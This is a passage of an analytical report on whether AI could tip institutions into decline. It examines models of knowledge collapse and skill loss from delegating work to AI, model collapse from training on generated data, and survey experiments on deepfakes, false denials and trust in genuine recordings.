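Even if AI spreads slowly, it may still spread too fast for some institutions, a danger called rate-induced tipping. In the newspaper example, the fastest rise in standards that the paper could survive was 0.385 when its outside support, c, was 0, but only 0.085 when c was −0.3. If real institutions behave similarly, earlier damage lowers the speed of change they can survive, and a pace that healthy courts and newsrooms could manage would overwhelm weakened ones. This is one way the accumulative hypothesis could hold despite slow adoption.

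Adopting AI slowly protects an organisation from its own haste but not from other people's use of AI. A court that takes ten years to adopt AI could still receive AI-forged evidence next month. A school has to deal with AI-written essays whether or not its teachers use AI. Like the attackers mentioned earlier, students, job applicants and many others can create work for an institution that has not adopted AI itself.

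Generative AI gained users faster than personal computers did, but it may have spread more slowly when measured by hours of use. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites a survey in which 40% of US adults were using generative AI in August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached only 20% in three years, but they were expensive, while a chatbot cost little or nothing to try. Most people also used AI so rarely that it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

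These figures are more than two years old, and the share of working hours has probably risen since. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that regulators could act too late if adoption were very fast. In 2025 they had seen no example of this in consequential tasks, but they called the adoption rate a key metric to track. A single survey gives little information about speed. To compare the pace of AI with the pace at which institutions adapt, researchers need answers to the same question at several dates and some measure of how fast institutions are changing.

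Figures on AI use don't show how deeply people depend on it. A chatbot's weekly user count includes both people who asked for a recipe and people who can no longer write a report without help. A survey of whether firms use AI counts a firm that made one advertisement with it the same as a firm that runs its accounts on it. Hours of use are a better measure but can still mislead. A nurse might spend only a few minutes a day with a tool that sorts patients by priority, yet after some years the hospital might have nobody who could sort them without it. A more direct test of dependence is to take the tool away, then measure how far performance falls and how long it takes to recover.

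## Mathematical models of lost skill and knowledge

The scenarios above rely on feedback loops of unspecified strength. Researchers have to specify that strength when they write a loop as an equation, as they did in several models published in 2026. In these models, people hand work to AI, lose a skill or stop adding to shared knowledge, and then rely on AI more. Whether such a model has a tipping point usually depends on the assumed speed at which people can rebuild a skill or body of knowledge that has almost disappeared.

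### Shared knowledge and personal advice

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents the most detailed of these models. The model is purely theoretical, and the working paper has not been peer-reviewed.

In the model, each person has to guess two numbers. The first is the same for the whole community and represents general knowledge, such as how a disease works. It drifts from one period to the next, as new diseases and treatments appear. The second is different for every person and represents context-specific knowledge, such as what is wrong with one patient. A guess succeeds if it is within one unit of the true number. In the simplest version, people gain only if both guesses succeed, because a list of symptoms is no use to a doctor who doesn't know what they mean. Economists call two kinds of knowledge like these complements, meaning that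 having more of one makes the other more valuable.

Effort improves a doctor's guesses about both the patient and the disease. When she works through a difficult case, she gets a private signal about the patient and produces a faint public signal about the disease, which everyone who comes later can use. Her own contribution to the public signal is too small to benefit her, so she decides how hard to work based only on what she will learn about the patient.

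AI in this model only gives advice on individual cases, so it replaces the private signal that was the doctor's only reason to make an effort. She works less, which is sensible for her because her decisions improve. But the next group of doctors inherits less general knowledge, which makes understanding their own patients less valuable to them, so they work less too. Acemoglu and colleagues call the end point of this reinforcing feedback knowledge collapse, a steady state in which shared general knowledge has vanished. Nobody can then use the AI's advice, even if it is still excellent.

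### Why the cost of effort decides the outcome

Let X be the precision of the community's estimate of the general number, meaning one divided by the variance. A larger X means better general knowledge. It changes from one period to the next like this:

1/X(next) = 1/(X + λE) + Σ²

E is the total effort of everyone who pools knowledge, and λ is how much each unit of effort adds to the pool. Σ² is how much the world changes between periods. Effort raises precision, and change lowers it by making old knowledge out of date.

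Suppose Σ² is 1 and X is 0.01, so the variance is 100. If nobody makes an effort, the variance rises to 101 and X falls to about 0.0099. The loss is about 0.0001, which is X². The loss is close to X² whenever X is small, so people have to make an effort proportional to X² to keep a small stock of knowledge from shrinking.

How much effort people make depends on its cost, which the model sets at e^α/α for effort e, with α above 1. A person adds effort until the marginal cost, e^(α−1), equals the marginal benefit. That benefit is proportional to the chance of guessing the general number correctly, since the private signal is worthless otherwise. When X is small, the community's estimate is spread over a range about 1/√X wide, so the chance of landing within one unit of the truth is proportional to √X. Effort is therefore proportional to X^(1/(2(α−1))).

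With α = 1.2 this is X^2.5, and with α = 1.5 it is X. Leaving constants aside, the comparison looks like this:

| Stock X | Effort needed (X²) | Effort supplied, α = 1.2 | Effort supplied, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.01 |

At α = 1.2 people supply too little, and the shortfall gets worse as X shrinks, so a small stock shrinks towards zero. At α = 1.5 they supply more than enough and the stock grows back. The constants change the numbers but not which column shrinks faster. The exponent equals 2 at α = 1.25, and collapse is a stable state only if α is below that value.

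Equivalently, collapse is stable only if the elasticity of effort, 1/(α − 1), exceeds 4. This elasticity measures how strongly people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. A 10% fall in the reward cuts effort by about a third at an elasticity of 4, and by about a fifth at an elasticity of 2. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that compulsory training, such as the years doctors spend in medical school, makes effort less elastic.

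When the elasticity is below 4, more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge, but the decline is smooth and knowledge returns to its one stable level after any shock. In this range, knowledge approaches zero only as the AI's accuracy grows without limit.

### How accuracy widens the region of collapse

When the elasticity is above 4, a community can have two stable states, one with a high stock of knowledge and one with none, separated by a threshold. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that more accurate AI lowers the high state and raises the threshold until the two meet and the high state disappears. The newspaper in the first section lost its good state through the same kind of fold.

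Solving their equations with invented constants shows the effect. In this example, α is 1.2, Σ² is 1, and people without AI are right about their own case 68% of the time. The community is large enough to sustain a high stock without AI. The AI's accuracy is measured as the precision of its advice, on the same scale as X.

| AI accuracy | Right about own case | Threshold stock | High stock | Both guesses right, long run |
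|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 0.01 | 0.78 | 43% |
| 0.1 | 71% | 0.03 | 0.65 | 41% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 0.11 | 0.42 | 35% |
| 0.25 | 74% | none | none | 0% |

The high state disappears at an accuracy of about 0.23, when the AI has improved people's judgement of their own cases by only five percentage points. Knowledge in the model is therefore fragile when effort is very elastic.

The AI helps at first. When AI with an accuracy of 0.2 arrives, the stock of general knowledge is still 0.78, and the share of people who get both guesses right rises from 43% to 45%. As the stock later falls to 0.42, that share drops to 35%. A short study done just after the AI arrived would find an improvement.

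In this example, any AI makes people worse off in the long run. With other constants, some AI helps, and the best level of accuracy is below the level that causes collapse. For very large communities, the best level approaches 1/α of the critical level, or 83% of it when α is 1.2.

Pooling knowledge more widely has the opposite effect of better AI. If the community in the example were ten times larger, the critical accuracy would rise from about 0.23 to about 0.78. But the critical accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the community's size, so each further gain of that amount would require another tenfold increase in size.

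Acemoglu and colleagues also relax the assumption that AI contributes nothing to general knowledge. In one extension, better AI helps people pool what they know. General knowledge still falls to zero as AI advice becomes more accurate, unless pooling improves fast enough (for α = 1.2, faster than e raised to 2.5 times the accuracy). In a second extension, AI produces a fixed amount of new general knowledge, as it already can in games and formal proofs, where a computer can check the answer. General knowledge then never falls to zero, though more accurate advice still lowers it.

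A further extension weakens the link between private and public learning. If people's contribution to the public signal varies with the square root of their effort, halving their effort cuts that contribution by only about 30%. Collapse then requires α − 1 below 1/8, which is equivalent to an elasticity above 8.

### A moratorium followed by a cap

The proposed remedy is to add random noise to the AI's advice so that it is less accurate. If the stock of knowledge has fallen below the threshold, a regulator first suppresses the advice completely, which forces people to rely on their own effort and lets the stock recover. The regulator then allows the advice again, with a permanent cap on its accuracy. The MIT Stone Center, which published the working paper, says in its summary that both phases are generally necessary. However, the first phase is unnecessary if the stock is still high enough.

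In the example, suppose AI with an accuracy of 0.25 has brought the stock down to 0.05. Capping the accuracy at 0.2 would not stop the fall, because the threshold at that accuracy is 0.11. This is hysteresis, since a community with a high stock would have been safe at 0.2. A complete ban lowers the threshold to 0.01, so the stock climbs back towards 0.78, and the regulator can then safely allow an accuracy of 0.1.

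A community can undo the decline until its stock of knowledge falls below 0.01. After that, even a complete ban would not restore the knowledge, and the community would have to pay or compel people to learn, or find a better way of pooling what they know. In the example, the stock halves within seven periods but takes more than 200 to fall to 0.01. The model does not fix the length of a period, and other constants would give other times, but the equation makes the final stage slow because a small stock X loses only about X² per period.

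### Skill and delegation

*The enrichment paradox* concerns individual skill instead of shared knowledge. In it, three electrical engineers at Kyungpook National University in South Korea track people's skill (H) and the share of tasks they delegate to AI (D), each on a scale from 0 to 1.

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD²(1 − D)

In the first equation, α is the speed of learning and is unrelated to the cost of effort above. People learn only on tasks they do themselves, and they learn faster if they already have some skill. The constant ε, set at 0.01, lets someone with no skill begin again through teaching. The last term is forgetting, which occurs at a rate β on the tasks people delegate. In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI's ability K exceeds their own skill, and more still when others are delegating.

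For any K below 1, the loop has two stable states, one where people have full skill and delegate nothing and one where they have no skill and delegate everything. The engineers report a critical threshold at K of about 0.85, but in their equations the full-skill state disappears only when K reaches 1, where the AI matches a fully skilled person.

The lower figure comes from simulations of 100 people whose skill and delegation vary at random. Average final skill stayed above 0.80 for K below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. The engineers define the threshold as the steepest point on this curve. In the main text they attribute it to noise pushing people over the boundary between the two states, but in the supplement they report the same threshold in the equations without noise, so noise can't be the whole explanation.

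The starting point probably matters more. The simulated people begin with a skill of about 0.8 and delegate about 10% of their tasks, which puts them near the boundary. In a supplementary analysis, people who begin with a skill of 0.95 and delegate 2% of their tasks keep nearly all their skill at every K below 1. The threshold of 0.85 is therefore specific to this population and would move if people started out more skilled.

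The data supporting the model also provide little evidence about a threshold. The engineers estimated how fast people forget from trials and records in four fields. They used one observed decline from each field, and a model with one adjustable rate can always match one number. Their main test uses 102 mathematics scores from 15 countries in PISA, an international school test, with each country's internet use as a proxy for delegation. The model accounts for about 95% of the variation in scores with three shared parameters.

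But internet use is a poor measure of how much thinking pupils delegate, since they also use the internet to study. More importantly, replacing D with internet use removes the second equation, which contains K and makes delegation self-reinforcing. The fit therefore tests whether scores fall as internet use rises, and many explanations without a tipping point would predict that too. The engineers acknowledge that the evidence supports their forgetting rates but not a threshold.

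They also place real AI models on the K scale by dividing each model's score on four professional and academic tests by a human expert's score. GPT-3.5 averages 0.57, GPT-4 (released by OpenAI in March 2023) averages 0.86, and GPT-4.1 (April 2025) reaches 0.96. Taken literally, these scores mean that AI passed the threshold more than three years ago, but the engineers caution that test scores overstate competence at real work. The simulation's steps also have no stated length, so nobody can work out when the collapse should have become visible. This makes the threshold very hard to test.

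### How long relearning would take

The engineers call the loss of skill practically irreversible. They give the timescale for recovery as 1/(αε), or 100/α, which is 2,000 units of time at their learning speed of α = 0.05. They write that a society that delegated to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without it to recover.

Solving their learning equation directly gives a much shorter time. This calculation does not appear in the paper. With D set to zero, the time to go from no skill to half skill is

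ln(102)/(1.01α) ≈ 4.6/α

or about 92 units when α is 0.05. The figure of 2,000 treats the very slow first steps as the pace of the whole recovery, but learning speeds up as skill returns, because skilled people learn faster. The engineers' own sensitivity analysis puts recovery at about 78 units, which also contradicts the longer figure. For comparison, people who delegate everything lose half their skill in about 23 units at the baseline forgetting rate. Relearning would take roughly four times as long as forgetting, which is slow but nowhere near centuries for a decade.

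This assumes that nobody delegates during the recovery. If AI remains available, people without skill have good reason to keep using it, and D stays close to 1. People stay in the bad state mainly because they choose to keep delegating, and a rule could change that choice.

The engineers simulate such rules at K = 0.9. Requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI raises their final skill from 0.16 to 0.31, and requiring 40% raises it to 0.53. The engineers describe the 20% rule as preserving 92% more skill. That ratio is correct, but people who began at about 0.8 would still lose more than half their skill. AI that breaks down a quarter of the time has a similar effect, raising final skill from 0.13 to 0.35, because each failure forces people to practise.

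People might also use the time AI saves them to get better at something else. The engineers modeled this with two skills. When AI could do only one of them, people who moved all their spare time to the other ended up slightly more capable overall. When AI could do both, both skills collapsed.

### Where other models get their thresholds

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, which people maintain by exploring and making mistakes. If z is that ability and s is the amount of exploring, then

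dz/dt = ηs·z^γ(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z

The first term represents rebuilding and the second represents decay. AI that gives people finished answers reduces s. In Battu's main example, γ is 2 and the level of exploration before AI is 0.85. Ability then has a stable high state at about 0.95 and a threshold at about 0.05. As AI reduces exploration, these two values move closer, and they meet at an ability of 0.5 when exploration falls to 0.5. Any further reduction in exploration sends ability to zero.

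If people stop using AI after the high state has disappeared, ability recovers by itself unless it has already fallen below 0.05. Battu adds that people may perform well on familiar work throughout the decline, because they need this ability mainly when circumstances change.

The threshold exists because Battu assumes that γ is greater than 1, meaning that rebuilding becomes disproportionately harder as ability declines, for instance because there are fewer mentors. Near zero, z² is far smaller than z, so decay outpaces rebuilding. If γ were 1/2, rebuilding would follow √z, which is far larger than z near zero, and ability would recover smoothly. Acemoglu and colleagues' condition works in the same way. In both models, whether a society can tip depends on what happens when almost no skill or knowledge is left, where researchers have the least data. Battu also points out that AI would increase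 exploration and reverse the result if it offered competing hypotheses for people to test.

Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, start with equations that psychologists use to study ageing. These link fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems, to crystallised intelligence, the knowledge that people build up. The original equations are linear, so they cannot have a fold. Jolakoski and colleagues make tipping possible by adding AI, which alters the links between the two abilities along curves that level off. If reasoning contributes too little to knowledge, the stable state disappears. With other parameter values, the two abilities rise and fall in a repeating cycle. The researchers describe irreversible decline as a modelling hypothesis because there are almost no long-term studies of AI use.

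A claimed threshold may not be a tipping point. In *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026) model the links between human thinking, data quality and the ability of AI models, and report that a critical level of reliance on AI separates healthy growth from decline. But for any fixed level of reliance, their printed equations are linear. Solving them gives a single stable resting point at every level of reliance above zero, and that point moves smoothly as reliance rises. They place the threshold where simulated data quality changes fastest, but any curve that is not a straight line has a steepest part, so finding one is not evidence of tipping. The model still describes a harm, which grows smoothly as reliance on AI rises.

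### When AI learns from its own output

Wu and colleagues' model includes a separate problem, model collapse, in which AI models trained repeatedly on text or images produced by earlier models deteriorate. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that this happens and that rare cases disappear first.

In a simple example, a program estimates the mean and variance of people's heights from 100 measurements. It then generates 100 artificial heights from those estimates, makes new estimates from the artificial heights alone, and repeats. The simplest estimate of variance, the average squared distance from the sample's own mean, comes out 1% too low on average with 100 measurements, so each round loses another 1% on average. After 100 rounds the variance is about 37% of the true value on average, and after 500 rounds it is below 1%, so the artificial heights no longer include very tall or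 very short people.

If the program instead keeps the original measurements and adds each artificial batch to them, each new batch makes up a smaller share of the total, and the loss in round k is only 1/(100k²) of the variance. These losses add up to less than 2% of the true variance however long the program runs, so keeping the original data prevents the collapse in this example.

The same remedy would not prevent knowledge collapse. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, nobody throws away old knowledge, but its value falls as the world changes. Even if a library keeps every medical textbook, doctors still need to study new diseases. Model collapse in the example is gradual, with no threshold, and the people who run the program can stop it by changing how they handle data. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) describes model collapse as a statistical property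 of repeated training and knowledge collapse as dependent on people's incentives and institutions, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

### Whether the assumptions hold

Kallel and El Louadi wrote their paper in response to a model by Acemoglu and colleagues, and partly to social media posts claiming that the model proves AI will destroy human knowledge. They think the model identifies a real harm that people do to one another without noticing. Their main objection is that no one has measured its central quantity, the elasticity of effort.

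This gap is serious because the model has no stable collapse below an elasticity of 4. Programmers, for example, posted about a quarter fewer questions on Stack Overflow in the six months after ChatGPT appeared, but calculating an elasticity would also require measuring how much the reward for working out an answer had fallen. If it fell by 5%, effort is very elastic in the model's sense, but if it fell by 50%, effort is not elastic. Kallel and El Louadi also note that programmers may be reasoning just as much in private chats and company documents, where researchers can't see it.

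How people use the time they save matters as much. If a doctor who spends less time on routine cases uses it to study rare diseases, the stock of general knowledge could grow. Kallel and El Louadi argue that if people systematically redirected their effort this way, the model's central mechanism would fail. The two-skill simulation suggests a limit, since AI may eventually give equally good advice on the rare diseases. Researchers could observe which of these happens.

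They also object that the model rules out AI producing general knowledge. The extensions described above partly address this objection, since some AI-made knowledge prevents a total collapse but not a decline. How fully they address it depends on how much AI can discover in fields such as medicine, where checking an answer is slow and expensive.

Another objection is that the line between general and context-specific knowledge may not be fixed. A conversation between a chatbot and one patient is context-specific, but a company that trains its next model on millions of such conversations may turn them into general knowledge. In that case, private use of AI would add to a shared stock of knowledge, although the company would own it.

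Kallel and El Louadi also point to a long history of similar alarms. Plato, for instance, has Socrates warn that writing will weaken people's memory. Past false alarms are a reason to be cautious about new ones, but earlier tools mostly replaced narrow skills. The engineers at Kyungpook estimate that calculators cover about 1% of cognitive tasks, and they assume 70% for current AI. Both figures are rough guesses, but in their model a tool that does one narrow thing very well is harmless, while one that does many things well is dangerous.

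The model also leaves out overlapping generations, which could slow a collapse. Its people live for one period, and then a new group replaces them. Real doctors work for 30 or 40 years, so those who trained before AI will still be practising and teaching long after it arrives. A skill that lasts a whole career is also worth more effort than one that is useful for only one period, which gives young doctors more reason to learn. But overlap could also hide the problem, because a hospital whose senior staff can still work without AI may look safe until they retire. It would then have fewer people left to train replacements.

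Finally, Kallel and El Louadi consider the moratorium and cap politically infeasible. A government would have to make a useful product worse on purpose to prevent a loss that most people could not see. In the example above, voters under a ban would first notice that their decisions had got worse, because the stock of knowledge takes time to recover. Companies and countries that ignored the cap would also gain an advantage in the meantime. Kallel and El Louadi prefer to strengthen how people check and share knowledge. This is also consistent with the model, since better pooling raises the accuracy of advice that a community can tolerate. It would cost money, but nobody would have to give up good advice.

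## Experiments on deepfakes, false denials and trust

Researchers would need years to watch a profession lose a skill, but a person's trust in a recording can change within minutes. This makes it possible to test parts of the feared loss of trust in evidence by experiment. The worry centres on deepfakes, which are videos, images or sound that AI has fabricated or altered, often so that a real person appears to say something they never said. The feared loop runs as follows:

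1. Convincing fakes become cheap.
2. People discount recordings, including genuine ones.
3. Guilty people gain by calling genuine recordings fake.
4. Honest evidence earns less for the reporters, witnesses and investigators who supply it.
5. They record less and check less.
6. Fakes make up more of what people see, so people discount recordings further.

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron use the term "liar's dividend" for what people gain by falsely dismissing genuine evidence. Easily made fakes start a decline in trust, but the decline sustains itself only if lower trust reduces the supply of honest evidence enough to lower trust again.

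### How much a recording proves

Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a minister took a bribe. If he took it, there is a 50% chance that a genuine recording exists. If he didn't, there is a probability f that somebody has made a fake. For simplicity, assume nobody fakes a recording of a bribe that really happened. A recording that appears to show the bribe is then released.

Imagine 1,000 such ministers and set f at 0.05. Of the 100 who took bribes, 50 appear in genuine recordings. Of the 900 who didn't, 45 appear in fakes. So 50 of the 95 recordings are genuine, and the viewer should be about 53% sure of the bribe. In general,

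belief = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.9f)

Belief is about 98% at f = 0.001, 53% at f = 0.05 and 22% at f = 0.2. At f = 0.5 it is 10%, the same as before the viewer saw the recording, so the recording provides no evidence.

The viewer reasons correctly throughout. When fakes are common, doubt protects innocent ministers as well as guilty ones. But viewers don't know f and have to guess it. A guilty minister who talks about deepfakes can gain by raising the viewer's guess from 0.001 to 0.05, even if nobody has made a new fake. A news report that warns about deepfakes could have the same effect.

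Belief falls smoothly as f rises, with no threshold. A tipping point needs the further link from lower trust to less honest evidence.

### When the loop would tip

Let b be the viewer's belief and g the chance that a real bribe leads to a genuine recording, which was 50% above. Then

b = g / (g + 9f)

Now let g depend on b, because people put less effort into recording and checking when audiences don't believe the result. The table gives the level at which belief settles in three invented cases, each starting from high trust.

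| f | g stays at 50% | g falls in proportion to b | g falls with b² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 0.005 | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| 0.01 | 85% | 82% | 76% |
| 0.02 | 74% | 64% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 53% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 22% | 0% | 0% |

When g falls in proportion to b, belief declines faster and reaches zero at f = 1/18, or about 0.056, but it never jumps. It recovers if fakes become rarer, as long as a little trust remains. When g falls with b², the state with high trust disappears at f = 1/72, or about 0.014. Belief is still 50% at that point, and then collapses to zero. This is the same kind of fold as in the newspaper equation. Cutting f back to 0.01 would not restore trust once belief had dropped below about 24%.

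Suppose a 1% fall in belief cuts the supply of genuine recordings by k%. The formula for b implies that a 1% fall in supply cuts belief by a further (1 − b)%. The losses grow from round to round only if k(1 − b) is greater than 1, which explains the difference between the cases. At a belief of 98%, k would have to exceed 50, which is hard to imagine, but at 50% it would only have to exceed 2. The loop is therefore weak while people mostly trust recordings and gets stronger as trust declines.

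Viewers could also weaken the loop by waiting for a second recording from an independent source. At f = 0.05, this raises their belief from 53% to 92%, as long as a forger can't easily fake both recordings. Reliable digital signatures on genuine recordings would help in a similar way.

### Whether false denials pay

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about one of four real incidents in which a politician had made an offensive or embarrassing remark, or in two of the experiments watched a video of it. The politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, were no longer active. In four of the experiments, some participants saw no response from the politician, while others read a false denial written by the researchers. One version appealed to uncertainty,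 claiming that nobody can know what is true amid so much misinformation. The other appealed to loyalty, blaming the politician's opponents and trying to rally supporters.

When the scandal was presented as text, both denials raised support for the politician. Averaged over the four experiments, the appeal to uncertainty raised it by 0.17 standard deviations and the appeal to loyalty by 0.21. A gain of 0.2 moves a typical participant from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile. In the first experiment, 44% of those who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a denial. Even members of the opposing party became less hostile.

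Denials of videos brought no detectable gain in support in three of four tests. The exception was the appeal to loyalty in November 2022, which raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. Schiff and colleagues could not establish why this result differed from the one in 2021. The share of people who had not heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8%, but the later experiment also took place just after an election and used a different pool of participants. The denials also differed between text and video. The politician only had to call a text story false and misleading, but against a video he had to make the bolder claim that somebody had made a deepfake.

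*Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,085 people in which fake scandal videos badly damaged an innocent politician's reputation, but fake text stories did not. Crudely edited videos did as much harm as AI-made ones. People's trust in video, which protected genuine footage against false denials, therefore also made forgeries more harmful.

The denials did not consistently change what people believed had happened. Three of Schiff and colleagues' experiments showed no detectable effect on belief in the scandal. In a fourth, which asked more precisely whether the politician "really said" the words, belief fell from 44% to about 35%. Some participants may have supported the politician because they admired someone who fought back or welcomed an excuse to stay loyal. Such a denial helps the liar but does not make people discount evidence, so it would not drive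 the feared loop.

Trust in the media was also no lower than among participants who saw no response. It was already low, at between 23% and 33%, which left little room for a drop. In the remaining experiment, which used only text, the researchers compared the appeal to uncertainty with an apology and with a plain denial that did not mention misinformation. Trust in the media was 0.12 standard deviations lower after the appeal to uncertainty than after the apology, but this may only be because an apology raises trust by confirming that reporters got the story right. Support was 0.10 standard deviations higher after the appeal to uncertainty than after the apology. The appeal had no clear advantage over the plain denial, so the gain may have little to do with deepfakes or fake news and may be what liars have always gained by denying things.

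Fact-checking is a possible damping feedback. In one experiment, the gain in support disappeared among participants who read a statement rejecting the politician's claim. However, that gain was only 0.08 standard deviations and borderline significant, so there was little for the fact-check to remove.

Williamson, in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*, warns that these results predate the wide use of generative AI. Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found a clear dividend with video in a later test, run in early 2024. They showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, a genuine clip of one of two American politicians slurring their speech, and asked them to imagine seeing it on social media with the claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read a statement, again written by the researchers,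 in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership at about 4.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with about 3.0 for those who read the apology.

Much of the disagreement may arise because Schiff and colleagues' video experiments compared a false denial with silence, while Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology. We don't know how participants in Germany would have rated a politician who stayed silent. A rating of 3.0 would mean that the deepfake claim raised the politician's rating by the full 1.2 points. A rating of 4.2 would mean that the claim had no effect and the apology lowered the rating by 1.2 points.

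An apology doesn't always reduce support. In Schiff and colleagues' text experiments, the appeal to uncertainty had a smaller advantage over an apology than over silence, which suggests that apologising was no worse than saying nothing. But an apology for a tactless remark may win some sympathy, while an apology for being drunk at work admits a failing that bears directly on leadership. The videos also differed in familiarity. Participants found half of Schiff and colleagues' videos somewhat familiar, and people may be harder to persuade to doubt something they have seen before.

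Comparing a false denial with silence is the right way to test whether the denial itself has any effect. An apology is the right comparison if, as Grohmann and colleagues argue, a politician caught on video used to have no choice but to admit it. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, cites the case of Donald Trump, who apologised within hours when a recording of him boasting about groping women came out, then reportedly suggested the following year that it was not authentic.

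Grohmann and colleagues also asked people whether they thought the video was fake, on a scale from 1 (not manipulated) to 7 (manipulated). People doubted genuine video more after the deepfake claim than after the apology. For one politician, the average rating was 5.2 after the claim and 4.1 after the apology, and for the other it was 4.1 and 3.3. But in their statistical analysis, this doubt accounted for only about a sixth of the gap in leadership ratings. A rating of 4 means "undecided", so on average people were unsure whether the first politician's video was real even after reading that the politician had admitted to the incident.

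### Whether warnings make people doubt genuine video

In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) tested whether warnings about deepfakes help people reject fakes, as they are meant to. In the first of two online experiments, an actor posed as a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional treatment. The researchers also made a deepfake of the same speech. Each of 1,396 participants watched one version. Half saw a warning above the video that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said, but it did not claim that this particular video was fake.

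Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how far they agreed that the video was a deepfake. The warning raised the rating by 0.50 points for the fake and by 0.73 points for the real video. The difference between these increases was too small to be statistically reliable, so the warning increased suspicion of both videos about equally and did not help people tell them apart.

The second experiment used a genuine clip from 2002 in which the Republican politician Mitt Romney promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. The 1,925 participants all knew that he was a Republican, so the clip was likely to surprise them. Without the warning, 24% agreed that it was a deepfake, and 35% did with it. The warning also cut by 14 percentage points the share who correctly said that Romney had ever supported access to abortion, although all the participants had just watched him do so.

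In terms of the bribery example, the warning raised people's guess of f. This is good evidence that talk about fakes can make people discount genuine recordings, even when no fake is present. But Ternovski and colleagues tested only an alarming message placed directly above the video, and measured its effect within minutes. They caution that other ways of informing people may not have this side effect.

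British experiments likewise found that warnings did little to help people find the fakes. Hedrih (2024), in *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings*, reports that only 21.6% of participants picked out the deepfake from a set of five videos, against the 20% expected from guessing. People who watched only genuine videos were almost as likely to report something odd as people who watched a mixture. *Do content warnings help people spot a deepfake?* argues that if people cannot spot fakes even after a warning, they will have to rely on the judgement of content moderators. Labelling does not completely solve the problem either, since Clark and Lewandowsky, in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, found that deepfakes still influenced viewers despite warnings.

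Suspicion may also change how people watch. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026), an eye-tracking study, found no significant difference in gaze between real and AI-made videos. The researchers suggest that people watch differently when they know a video could be fake, because they look for flaws. People who look for flaws in a genuine video may well find some, as the British participants apparently did.

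### Video from newer generators

Ternovski and colleagues made their deepfake in 2020 by swapping one face for another. Newer systems generate whole scenes from a written description. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, tested 973 American adults in November 2025 with silent clips from three such systems: OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 and Midjourney. Each participant judged nine real and nine AI-made videos of everyday scenes on topics such as health or wildlife.

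Participants in Xue and colleagues' experiment correctly judged whether a video was real or AI-generated 62.5% of the time. They mistook 37% of the real videos for AI and 38% of the AI videos for real, so on average they didn't favor either answer. Earlier research had often found that people tend to assume a video is real. The difference could mean that the public has become more suspicious, but it could also come from the task, which asked people to look for AI in every clip. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it had no earlier group for comparison.

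These error rates matter most where fakes are rare. Suppose 5% of the videos in someone's feed are AI-made and she judges them as accurately as these participants did. Out of 1,000 videos, she would suspect 31 of the 50 AI-made ones and 347 of the 950 genuine ones, so about 92% of the videos she distrusted would be genuine. Most people don't examine every clip so closely, and the real share would depend on how often they become suspicious. But the example shows how general vigilance could lead people to distrust more genuine videos than fake ones.

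Participants were also poor judges of their own ability. The least accurate quarter were right 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing, but were 62% certain of their answers on average. Overconfident participants were more willing than others to share videos they thought were real and less willing to share videos they thought were AI-generated. If the same holds outside the experiment, a genuine recording that overconfident viewers wrongly dismiss will reach fewer people. This is the closest these experiments come to testing whether distrust reduces the reward for honest evidence, but it is only a correlation, based on what people said they would share.

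Comments by users of Sora's video platform suggest that suspicion can spread from videos to people. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) describes users who suspected that the comments and profiles around them were also AI-generated. Suspicion is reasonable on a platform full of AI-made video, so this doesn't show that these users distrust genuine news.

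The experiments by Schiff and colleagues and by Grohmann and colleagues predate these generators. Schiff and colleagues' finding that false denials work poorly against video is the most likely to be out of date. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes* suggests that falsely calling something a deepfake may become more effective as people grow more aware of deepfakes. Repeating the 2021 experiment with the same videos and a silent comparison group would show whether this has happened.

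### The supply of honest evidence

These experiments measured how audiences react, so they help show whether people discount recordings and whether false denials benefit the people who make them. None of them gave anyone the chance to produce evidence, so they don't show whether reporters, witnesses and investigators would record and check less if trust fell, and therefore how large k is.

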